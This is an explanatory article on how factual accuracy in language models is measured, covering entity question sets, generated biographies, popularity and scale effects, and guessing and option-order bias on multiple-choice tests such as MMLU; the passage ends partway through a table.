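# Measuring factual accuracy in language models with entity questions and generated biographies

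## What the tests ask and what they are meant to measure

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, from which it learns many facts about people, places, companies and works of art. It can then answer questions in ordinary prose, but the answers may be false, and their tone gives little warning when they are. Researchers have built tests to measure how often this happens, and two designs are widely used. One uses short questions about named things, each with a single expected answer. The other checks the statements in a whole biography written by the model.

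An entity is the named thing that a question is about, such as a particular person, town, film or company. Databases store facts about entities as knowledge triples, which consist of a subject, a relation and an object. For example, Arve Furset is a Norwegian composer and jazz keyboard player who is not very famous. The triple for his birthplace is (Arve Furset, place of birth, Askvoll), where Askvoll is a municipality in western Norway. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) made the EntityQuestions dataset by inserting names from such triples into fixed templates. Their example question in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* is "Where was Arve Furset born?"

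### How a model arrives at an answer

Training leaves behind a large set of numbers, the weights, and no list of triples that anyone could look up. To answer a question, the model computes from its weights a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product, which Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, write in this form:

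P(answer | question) = P(a₁ | question) × P(a₂ | question, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | question, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correct answer is "Askvoll", which a model splits into "Ask" and "voll". The model gives "Ask" a probability of 0.2 and gives "voll" a probability of 0.9 after "Ask", so the whole name has a probability of 0.18. If "Bergen" is a single token with a probability of 0.3, software that always takes the most likely token will print Bergen every time, even though the correct answer is also fairly likely. Software that draws tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, will print Askvoll on about 18 tries in 100.

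Random drawing is also why a model can give different answers to the same question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Nothing in the procedure requires the answer to be true. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an account of experiments on the company's Claude models, points out that a model in training must always guess the next word. Wrong guesses are most likely for facts that rarely appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on the error rate for a simplified case in which the facts are arbitrary and follow no pattern. After the first stage of training, the model's error rate should be at least the share of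 facts that appear only once in the text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of the birthday answers wrong. Later training can teach a model to decline such questions, so the bound does not predict a finished model's error rate.

Search changes a model's input but not its weights. The system looks for relevant pages and places some of their text next to the question, and the model computes its probabilities from both. It can then copy "Askvoll" from a page. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) measured the effect by adding one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph to each question. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular entities (measured by Wikipedia page views), a model with 2.7 billion weights and a retrieved paragraph beat an unaided version of GPT-3, then one of the strongest models. On questions about popular entities, the extra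 paragraph sometimes misled large models and lowered their accuracy. Those models are long out of date, but it is still true that when search is on, we can't tell from a right answer whether the weights held the fact, and a wrong answer may come from a bad page.

To measure parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its weights alone, researchers run tests closed-book, meaning without search, tools or supplied text. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) and refers to an exam taken without books.

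Earlier datasets used similar questions. *TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains 95,000 question-answer pairs written by trivia enthusiasts, and *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) contains real Google queries whose answers annotators marked on Wikipedia pages. Both sets came with documents to read, which Roberts and colleagues left out. LAMA, introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), turned triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and ranked the model's candidates for the missing word.

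### One person, three tasks

The reference answer is the answer that the test treats as correct, here Askvoll. The grader decides whether a response matches the reference answer. It can be a rule that searches for the string "Askvoll", a person, or a second language model. An abstention is a response that declines to answer or commits to no answer. An evaluator can test a model on Furset's birthplace in three ways.

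| Task | What the model receives | What the evaluator can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Short question | "Where was Arve Furset born?" | Whether the model produces "Askvoll" unprompted, produces another place, or abstains |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options: Førde, Askvoll, Stryn, Florø | Whether the model selects Askvoll once the name is in front of it |
| Biography | "Tell me a bio of Arve Furset." | Which facts the model chooses to state, and how many of them survive a check |

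If the model answers the short question with "Askvoll", a lucky guess is unlikely, since Norway has several hundred municipalities. Answers for some other relations are easier to guess. *When Not to Trust Language Models* reports that models can often guess a nationality from clues in the name, and "Arve Furset" looks Norwegian. A model with no record of him could therefore name his country correctly. If the model answers "Bergen", the evaluator learns that it did not produce the fact on this attempt, but very little about why. An abstention is even harder to interpret, because the model might have answered correctly under instructions that discouraged abstaining.

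The multiple-choice version, the format used by the exam-style benchmark MMLU, does not require the model to produce the name. A random guess is right one time in four, and a model might also prefer Askvoll for reasons unrelated to Furset, for instance because the other three places fit the wording poorly. However, the format allows a comparison with the open question. If a model answers "Bergen" to the open question but reliably selects Askvoll from the list, regardless of the order of the options, it has some association between the man and the place that the open question failed to bring out.

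The biography has no single reference answer, so the evaluator has to break it into statements and check each against a body of text such as Wikipedia, as the FActScore method does. Unlike the other two tasks, this one also lets the model choose which facts to include and build on its own errors. The model may correctly describe Furset as a composer and pianist but never mention a birthplace, in which case the evaluator learns nothing about that triple. Or it may say he was born in Bergen and then add a Bergen childhood and a Bergen school, so that one wrong fact leads to two more.

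Most people would call a false "Bergen" a hallucination, but researchers disagree about what the word means. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves it for output that is inconsistent with the model's training text or with the input, and treats errors about the world as a separate matter of factuality. In one of its examples, a model whose training ended in September 2023 names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. After the 2024 Paris games that answer is false, but it agrees with the training text, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. A true answer can also be a hallucination, such as "Paris" when a user supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document.

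The narrower definition has some merit because outdated facts and invented ones need different fixes, but an evaluator cannot apply it without access to the training text. Tests that compare a response with an outside reference detect plausible falsehoods regardless of their origin.

### Four claims that a score might support

People draw at least four conclusions about a model from scores on such tasks: that it stores a fact, that it can state the fact when asked, that it can detect when it lacks an answer, and that it writes accurately at length. One of these may hold for a model when another does not, so we ask which of them each test or measure below supports.

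Storage is the hardest to observe from outside, because a model may hold a fact that its answers never contain. Gekhman and colleagues looked for such cases with about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions on spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They drew 1,000 answers per question from each of three small open models and had another model mark them right or wrong. Then they trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the answering model's internal activity, and calculated how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one. For comparison, they ranked the same answers by signals visible from outside, such as the probability the model gave each one.

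The internal ranking was better for all three models, by 40% on average in relative terms. The gap was 57% for the Gemma model but only 14% for the Llama model, so the average is not a reliable guide to other models. In 9% of the questions, the internal ranking placed the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced that answer once in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to add it to the list by hand. Some of this skill may come from the classifier itself, since it learned from graded examples, but it did not learn the tested facts from its training questions, which did not include them.

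*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates storage from recall using only models' behaviour, so it can include commercial models whose weights are secret. It uses 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as stored if the model usually supplies it when shown the original article up to the point where the answer would appear, either by continuing the text or by answering a question. It counts as known if the model usually answers each of four questions correctly without the article; in two of them, the model is given the object and must name the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3, among the strongest models of the time, stored 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34% when answering directly, and 11 to 12% even when allowed to reason first.

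Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success in two tasks but as known only after four out of four. Even on forward questions alone, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had stored. Recall was lower for little-known subjects. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages but directly recalled only 63.3% of those. A wrong answer about Furset's birthplace is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact, but good evidence that it can't reliably state it.

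A model's ability to recognize what it does not know shows in which questions it declines. Ideally, it abstains when its answer would have been wrong and answers otherwise. A model that declined every question would make no false statements, but it would also provide no information. As Bang and colleagues observe, abstaining prevents hallucination without adding knowledge.

Anthropic describes a mechanism for this inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model of the period. By default, a circuit leads the model to reply that it has too little information. When the question concerns a familiar entity, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entities" feature suppresses the circuit and the model answers. When asked about "Michael Batkin", a name unknown to it, the model declines to answer. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features, the model claimed fairly consistently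 that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention if the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. This could plausibly happen with someone like Furset, whose name might appear in album credits far more often than his birthplace appears anywhere. However, Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and the finding concerns a single model.

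Short questions give the least direct evidence about accuracy in long responses. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, built the SimpleQA question set around short answers because these are much easier to grade, and they left open whether accuracy on them carries over to long responses. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) give a reason for doubt in *FActScore*, where they found that statements in model-written biographies became less accurate towards the end. They suggest that the facts that come first, such as nationality and profession, are also repeated most often in training text, and that early errors lead to later ones. A birthplace usually appears in the opening line of a biography, so a model could answer every birthplace question correctly and still make errors in later paragraphs.

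## Question sets built from facts about entities

A set of short questions covers only a few thousand of the many millions of facts in an encyclopedia. An accuracy score is an average over those few thousand, so its meaning depends on how the facts were chosen. The facts in EntityQuestions and PopQA come from a database. People wrote the questions in SimpleQA, and a language model writes those in HalluLens.

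### EntityQuestions

Sciavolino and colleagues started from Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia. They chose 24 relations and wrote a question template for each by hand. A relation qualified only if it had enough triples (about 2,000) and was easy to turn into a clear question. They left out relations with few possible answers, such as gender, because these would have distorted the scores. Some of the chosen relations apply to people, such as place of birth, and others to different kinds of entities, such as headquarters.

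The triples came from T-REx, which pairs Wikidata triples with Wikipedia sentences as evidence. This pairing is useful for closed-book tests because most language models train on Wikipedia and have probably processed the evidence sentence. For each relation, the researchers drew up to 1,000 triples at random. They scored each relation separately and averaged the 24 scores, so a relation with 600 questions counted as much as one with 1,000.

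The set was originally built to test document retrieval. A dense retriever converts questions and passages into lists of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers resemble the question's, while the older method BM25 looks for shared words. Sciavolino and colleagues counted how often the answer appeared in the first 20 passages that each method returned. On Natural Questions, a dense retriever trained on that dataset succeeded for 80.1% of questions and BM25 for 64.4%. On EntityQuestions, the dense retriever succeeded for 49.7% and BM25 for 72.0%, and on the questions about birthplaces the figures were 25.4% and 75.3%. The dense retriever did well on common entities and much worse on rare ones.

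None of this required a model to answer from its weights, but later researchers removed the passages and asked the questions closed-book. Gekhman and colleagues did this to search for facts that models store but never output. *When Not to Trust Language Models* also used the questions closed-book, but could use only 82% of them. EntityQuestions gives each subject's name without a database identifier, so the study could look up a subject's popularity only if the name had a unique match in Wikidata.

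### PopQA

The same researchers built PopQA to study how popularity affects what a model can state. It has about 14,000 questions from 16 Wikidata relations, again with handwritten templates such as "Who was the director of [subj]?" The birthplace template, "In what city was [subj] born?", fits Arve Furset poorly because his birthplace, Askvoll, is a rural municipality. But the researchers tried various templates, and the results changed little. A question can have several reference answers. If Wikidata lists three occupations for a person, any of them counts as correct. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for PopQA*, each question comes with the Wikidata identifiers of its subject and object and the monthly Wikipedia page views of both.

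A purely random draw from Wikidata would have produced a set full of entities that hardly anyone looks up, with too few popular ones for comparison. The researchers therefore favoured better-known subjects. They kept a triple only if

f > exp(8R − 6)

where f measures how often the subject's names occur in an 800 MB sample of web text and R is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each triple. If f is a plain count, the rule is easy to work out. A subject whose names never occur in the sample cannot get in. A subject with one occurrence gets in whenever R is below 0.75, so three times in four. With eight or more occurrences it always gets in, because the right-hand side never exceeds e², about 7.4. Once a relation had 2,000 triples, the researchers stopped adding to it.

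The rule keeps out the most obscure entities, so even the least popular entities in PopQA have names that occur in a modest sample of the web. Because the rule matches strings of letters, it lets in an obscure entity if its name is a common word. One PopQA question, "What genre is Unknown?", refers to a fantasy magazine that ran from 1939 to 1943. GPT-3 replied that Unknown is not a specific genre of music.

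### SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues at OpenAI had people write the questions for SimpleQA. Each question had to have a single answer that would not change. For example, a writer could ask in which city Barack and Michelle Obama met, but not where they met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. Questions about a television series usually had to name the season. The answer also had to be available by the end of 2023, and the writer had to link to a page that supported it.

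A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept a question only if the two answers agreed and the annotators' sources came from at least two different websites. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the remaining 4,326 questions are still faulty.

SimpleQA also filtered its questions for difficulty. While writing a question, the annotator saw responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. If each response is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the question is kept with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which is about 34% when p is 10% and about 94% when p is 50%. Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figures will differ, but the filter clearly favours questions that GPT-4 found hard. A score of 40% on SimpleQA therefore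 doesn't mean that a model gets 60% of everyday factual questions wrong.

Wei and colleagues tested four Claude models from Anthropic to see whether the filter had produced questions that were hard only for OpenAI's models. All four also answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

The questions cover science, politics, art and many other topics. Dates make up 32.8% of the answers, people 24.1% and numbers 15.3%. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions, so the facts partly share a source with those in the database sets, but they are often much finer details. One question is about the exact date Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold. Underwood is a famous singer whose Wikipedia page has many readers, so a score based on the entity's popularity would make this question look easy, but few texts are likely to mention that date.

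### HalluLens

HalluLens includes a short-question task named PreciseWikiQA, for which Bang and colleagues generate 5,000 new questions for each evaluation. Fresh questions make it harder for a model to have seen the test in training. The source is a collection of 44,754 Wikipedia pages that carry a quality mark. Bang and colleagues sort these pages by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily a reader can reach a page by following links:

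H(page) = sum over all other pages of 1 / (number of clicks needed to reach this page)

If 300 pages link to an article directly and another 4,000 are two clicks away, these pages add 300 + 4,000/2 = 2,300 to its score. The researchers divide the pages into ten groups by centrality and draw 500 at random from each.

For each page, the software picks one section at random and a language model writes a question that the section answers. In a separate step, the model answers the question with the section in view, and this becomes the reference answer. The software discards answers longer than ten words. The researchers checked a subset of the reference answers and found that 97.2% were correct. The questions change with each run, but scores over three runs had an average standard deviation of only about one percentage point.

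Because every page carries a quality mark, even the least central group includes only subjects with long articles and would exclude, for example, a musician with a three-line article.

The four sets compare as follows.

| Set | Source of the facts | How the makers select them | What the average covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | Wikidata triples paired with a Wikipedia sentence | Up to 1,000 random triples for each of 24 relations | Relations, all with equal weight |
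| PopQA | Wikidata triples | 16 relations, better-known subjects favoured, at most 2,000 triples per relation | Questions, so relations with more questions count for more |
| SimpleQA | Web pages that the writers chose | Writers' choice, with at least one of four model responses wrong | Questions, with a tilt towards those that GPT-4 found hard |
| PreciseWikiQA (HalluLens) | Wikipedia pages with a quality mark | 500 pages from each of ten centrality groups | Questions, a tenth of them from each group |

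### How popularity affects accuracy

A model should be better at facts that its training text repeats often, but counting the repetitions is difficult. Companies rarely publish their training text, and even with access to it, a program has to work out which "Pierre" each mention refers to. Researchers therefore use substitutes such as page views, which measure how often people look up an entity, or link counts and harmonic centrality, which measure how well an article connects to others. *When Not to Trust Language Models* uses monthly page views because they are easy to obtain and available before the model answers. The researchers acknowledge that page views change over time and may not match how much people write about an entity.

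The researchers tested ten models closed-book: four OPT models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights, four GPT-Neo models with 1.3 to 20 billion, and two versions of the much larger GPT-3. GPT-3 answered 35% of PopQA correctly, and the largest GPT-Neo model answered 25%. For each relation, they calculated the correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and whether the model's answer was right. On a logarithmic scale, going from 100 views to 1,000 counts the same as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

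The correlation between an entity's popularity and the model's accuracy was positive for almost all relations. It reached roughly 0.4 for the newer GPT-3 version and only about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model. A correlation of 0.4 corresponds to 16% of the variation between right and wrong answers (0.4 squared), so page views predict accuracy on average but are a weak predictor for any single question. A model that gets most questions wrong at every level of popularity has few right answers for popularity to explain, so the small model's low correlation doesn't mean that it handles famous and obscure entities alike in any useful way.

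Some relations don't follow this pattern. For "country", accuracy was high at all levels of popularity, probably because models can guess the country from the entity's name. In the EntityQuestions data, accuracy on "capital" was high at both ends of the popularity scale, since many questions about obscure entities contain the answer. For example, the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is Marseille. The mix of relations may also explain why a Qwen model in *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) did worst on the second-least popular quarter of PopQA, with 26.85% correct, rather than on the least popular quarter.

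Low popularity does not always lead to more wrong answers. On PreciseWikiQA, Bang and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet got a larger share of the questions they attempted wrong when the page was less central. For Llama 3.1 405B this share stayed fairly even, but the model declined more often on the least central pages and answered fewer of those questions correctly.

### Whether larger models do better on obscure facts

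*When Not to Trust Language Models* is best known for its claim that larger models can reliably state facts about somewhat less popular entities, but that no practical increase in size would extend this ability far into the obscure ones. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion weights scored 15% and 16%, and the newer GPT-3 scored 19%. The overall scores imply that on the other 10,000 or so questions, GPT-3 scored about 41% and the 20-billion model about 29%. GPT-3's lead over the 20-billion model was thus about 12 points on the better-known subjects and 3 points on the obscure ones.

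The measurement was sound for those models, although GPT-3 differed from the others in more than size. The forecast was riskier, because it assumed that accuracy on obscure facts would stay flat beyond the largest model tested. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, describes a different pattern, in which accuracy on facts of a given obscurity follows an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = L / (1 + exp(−k(log N − m)))

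N is the number of weights, L the highest accuracy the curve can reach, k the curve's steepness and m the logarithm of the number of weights at which accuracy is half of L. More obscure facts have a larger m. With invented values of L = 100%, k = 4 and m = 12 (one trillion weights, in base-10 logarithms), going from 10 billion to 100 billion weights raises accuracy by less than 2 points, and going from 100 billion to one trillion raises it by 48. An evaluator who tested only the two smaller models would conclude that scale does not help.

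To test this, Li wrote or generated 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity and removed 89 with ambiguous names or other faults. Questions in the obscure tiers ask, for example, when a little-known institution was founded, or for the field and one paper of a rarely cited computer scientist. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, accuracy rose by about 15.9 points on average with each tenfold increase in size. The gain differed greatly between tiers.

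| Tier, from best known to most obscure | Points gained per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 7 | 2.2 |

Scale helped most with facts of middling obscurity. It helped little with the best-known facts, which even small models could state, or with the most obscure, which almost no open model could. Part of this pattern comes from how Li built the tiers. A question went into tier 4 if a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered it correctly and one with 32 billion did not, so accuracy in that tier was bound to rise between those two sizes. Li also dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, which removed some of the evidence against a steady trend. The tiers also reflect how hard a question is for models, which corresponds only loosely to popularity.

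Results from models that were not used to sort the questions are more informative. Tier 6 contains questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered but Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights, did not. GPT-5.5 answered 67.4% of them and GPT-5 answered 43.9%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the study, answered 16.5% directly and 46.4% when it could reason first. Even on tier 7 questions, which all the reference models missed, the strongest models scored 22 to 28%, though Li attributes some of this to lucky guesses and a few questions that belonged in an easier tier.

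OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so these figures show that recent models do better on obscure facts, but not that size is the reason. Li could separate size from age for open models. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Over the same period, small models became much better at reasoning tests. Li's explanation is that a model can learn a general method for solving problems and store it compactly, but has to store each institution's founding year separately.

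Size still only loosely predicts how accurate any one model is. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, prompted 20 models to write down facts about 500 entities from a nearly random selection of Wikipedia articles. They gave each model a score between 0 and 1 that combined the share of its statements that their reference texts confirmed with the share of reference facts that it mentioned. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.378, and the small Gemma 3 4B the lowest, 0.086. Llama 4 Scout came second to last with 0.117, even though it has 109 billion weights. Li also found that Llama 4 Scout was only as accurate as a typical model with about 18 billion weights, and suspects that its developers trained it to decline to answer too often.

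Calderon and colleagues sorted facts by the page views of the Wikipedia article they came from, which avoids the circularity of the tiers. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Recall improved less, and stored facts made up a growing share of failures as the models got larger.

For the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro, the popularity gap came almost entirely from recall. The model stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth, a difference of 5 points. It directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts in the first group and 63.3% in the second, a difference of 21 points. Multiplying the two rates for each group shows that the model stored and could directly recall about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the obscure ones. Reasoning before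 answering raised recall by 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 points for obscure ones.

We cannot compare that 60% directly with GPT-3's 19%, because the questions differ and Calderon and colleagues require correct answers to four versions of each. But one model stores nearly all the facts from little-visited pages, which contradicts the 2022 forecast. Large models now state many obscure facts that 2022 models could not, though they still do worse on these than on popular ones. Most models still cannot state the rarest facts in Li's set, and the old finding still holds for small models.

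### What frequency in the training text explains

All of these studies use substitutes for how often a fact occurs in training. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the entities in English Wikipedia so that they could count occurrences directly, then trained their own models on it. To make the labels, they combined Wikipedia editors' links with software that recognises names and works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. The labels can distinguish "Buffalo" the football team from the city. The models had 170 million, 600 million and 1 billion weights, tiny by current standards, and the best of them answered only 7.4% of PopQA correctly.

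With these labels, the researchers could count the passages that mention both the subject and the answer of a question. This count tracked accuracy better than the page views of either entity or the number of passages that mention only one of them. The result fits the Carrie Underwood example, where the singer is mentioned often but the certification date rarely. Larger models were better at facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for facts with fewer such passages. This pattern resembles the one from 2022, as expected for such small models.

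Gottesman and colleagues also tested the largest model on PopQA every 20,000 training steps and recorded which facts it had gained or lost since the previous test. The model generally learned frequent facts better. But it also learned 8% of the facts whose subject and answer appeared together in only one to ten passages, and forgot 5.2% of those whose subject and answer appeared together in more than a thousand. Frequency therefore does not fully explain what a model learns. Timing also seems to matter, and it varies by relation. The model learned most facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and most facts about religion between steps 60,000 and 80,000.

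The wording of the training text may also matter. Among frequent facts, those the model answered correctly had a larger share of passages that named both entities instead of using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". The rarest facts showed no such difference, since nearly all of their passages used full names. These are correlations from one small model. To test for a causal effect, the researchers suggest replacing the indirect mentions with names, retraining the model and checking whether it learns more.

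### How the mix of questions can reverse a ranking

Because accuracy depends on popularity, two models can change places when the share of popular questions changes. Suppose that model A answers 90% of questions about popular entities correctly and 20% of those about obscure ones, while model B answers 75% and 40%. If w is the share of popular questions in the test, the scores are

accuracy of A = 90w + 20(1 − w)

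accuracy of B = 75w + 40(1 − w)

| Share of popular questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 68% |
| 57% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 41% | 50.5% |

The models are the same in every row. A leads when popular questions make up more than four sevenths (about 57%) of the test, and B leads when they make up less. The lead can change only because each model is better in one of the two groups. If A were better in both, it would lead under any mix.

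*Beyond Math and Code* (2026) reports how much a training method called CorVer improved six models on PopQA, with the questions split into quarters by popularity. Llama 3.1 8B gained slightly more than Qwen3 4B over the whole set (4.72 points versus 4.43), but the Qwen model gained more on the less popular half of the questions (about 4.2 points versus about 2.5).

Researchers also use the name PopQA for selections from the full set, so readers comparing scores from different papers may not notice that the mix of questions has changed. *KARLA* (2026), for instance, reports PopQA scores for a subset of 1,399 entities, all with fewer than 100 Wikipedia views a week. A model's score on that subset doesn't measure how well it answers the questions about popular entities that make up much of the original.

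## How free answers differ from multiple-choice tests such as MMLU

Companies often report results on multiple-choice exams when they release a model. The best known is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It contains 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each question has four options, labelled A to D, and one is the reference answer.

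In the original MMLU procedure, the model receives up to five solved examples, then the question, its options and the word "Answer:". The software takes the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D as the model's choice. This yields an answer even when the four probabilities are almost equal, so the model cannot abstain. Many evaluators now let the model reason in writing before it names a letter.

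Some MMLU questions depend mainly on knowledge and others mainly on reasoning. One mathematics question uses made-up units, stating that 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and asks how many daps equal 42 baps. The model needs no facts about the world to convert 42 baps to 70 yaps and then to 40 daps. A medical question describes a patient with low blood calcium after thyroid surgery and asks which damaged vessel caused it, which requires both knowledge of anatomy and several steps of reasoning. A wrong answer to such a question could come from a missing fact or a reasoning error. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3 could state the rule for the order of arithmetic operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

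GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, while its three smaller versions scored near the 25% expected from chance. The researchers estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using exam statistics where they had them and educated guesses elsewhere. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) reports that GPT-4 later reached 88.7%. The strongest models of 2026 score around 90% or higher, which makes it hard to tell them apart by their MMLU scores.

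### Two differences between MMLU and the entity tests

MMLU differs from a test such as PopQA in both content and format. It covers school and professional subjects, with few questions about particular entities, and the model chooses an answer instead of producing one. A test can differ from PopQA in only one of these ways.

| Content | The model chooses | The model produces |
|---|---|---|
| School and professional subjects | MMLU | MMLU questions without their options |
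| Facts about particular entities | Furset's birthplace with four places to choose from | EntityQuestions, PopQA, SimpleQA |

The content matters because a model can work out many exam answers from general principles, but it can't work out the link between Arve Furset and Askvoll that way. A model's MMLU score could therefore rise without the model becoming more accurate about people and places, just as the newer small models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reasoned better without knowing more obscure facts. To isolate the effect of format, researchers have to keep the questions the same and change only how the model answers.

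### How much guessing adds

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share x of the questions and picks at random among the four options on the rest. Its expected score s is

s = x + (1 − x)/4

Solving for x gives

x = (4s − 1)/3

If a model guesses at random among MMLU's four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 85% means that it knows 80 out of 100 answers and gets 5 of the other 20 right by luck. On a single subject with 100 questions, luck would typically move this score by about two points in either direction. With k options and a score of s, the share of answers the model knows is x = (ks − 1)/(k − 1). On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with up to ten options, a score of 85% would mean that the model knows 83.3% of the answers if every question had ten options.

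Correcting for guessing can reverse a comparison. GPT-3's score of 43.9% on MMLU falls to 25% after the correction. A later version scored 35% on PopQA, which needs little correction because a random guess rarely succeeds there. The MMLU score is therefore higher than the PopQA score before correction but lower afterward. We still can't tell from the corrected scores which format is harder, because the two tests also differ in content.

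The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, but a model may be able to rule out some of the options. A model that knows 70% of the answers and can narrow the rest down to two options also scores 85%, since 70 + 30/2 = 85. Misconceptions have the opposite effect. A model that confidently chooses a wrong option on 5% of the questions has to know about 82% of the answers to reach the same score. An x of 80% is therefore a rough estimate.

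### Changing the order of the options

Models guess some answer letters more often than others. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran MMLU four times for each model, putting the right answer at A for every question in one run, at B in the next, and so on. The table gives the gap in points between each model's best and worst run.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer after five solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning |
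|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

GPT-5.2's gap rose to 8.1 points when the solved examples included written reasoning, and to 20.8 points on a Chinese translation. Position had almost no effect on models that reason at length before answering.

Much of this effect cancels out on the ordinary test because the right answers are spread over all four letters. A model that always chose A would have a gap of 100 points in this experiment but would score about 25% on MMLU. The gap therefore exaggerates how much position distorts a normal score.

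Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, studied when position makes a difference. They gave 41 open models questions from 12 benchmarks and rotated the options until each had appeared at every letter. If a model sticks with Askvoll in all four rotations, its answers fall once on each letter and reveal no preference. Only questions on which the answer changes can make the letter counts uneven, which leads to an exact identity:

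unevenness of all letter choices = share of questions with a changing answer × unevenness among those questions

More accurate models changed a much smaller share of their answers (a rank correlation of −0.95). Within a model, answers changed mostly on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, so a preference for a letter seems to work mainly as a tie-breaker. One remedy, combining the probabilities from an ordering and its reverse, made answers more stable, but partly by settling on the same wrong option each time.

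*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options on a US law school admission test altered 0.5 to 6.2% of the answers from leading models and 25 to 30% of those from small models. The small models gained about as many right answers as they lost, so their accuracy hardly changed.

Older studies reported larger effects, partly because of how they measured them. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found gaps of roughly 13 to 75 points between the most and least favourable orders for GPT-4 and its predecessor InstructGPT. They used the right answers to select these orders, which no ordinary test would do.

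Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the MMLU answer options for ten open models. They counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in both the original order and a shuffled one. All ten models scored lower on this measure, but so would any test-taker who guesses. A guess has a 1/4 chance of being right once and a 1/16 chance of being right both times, so if a model knows a share x of the answers and guesses the rest, its predicted score is x + (1 − x)/16. The last column below gives this prediction, calculated from the original scores.

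| Model | Original score | Right in both orders | Predicted from guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80.3% | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 66.4% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
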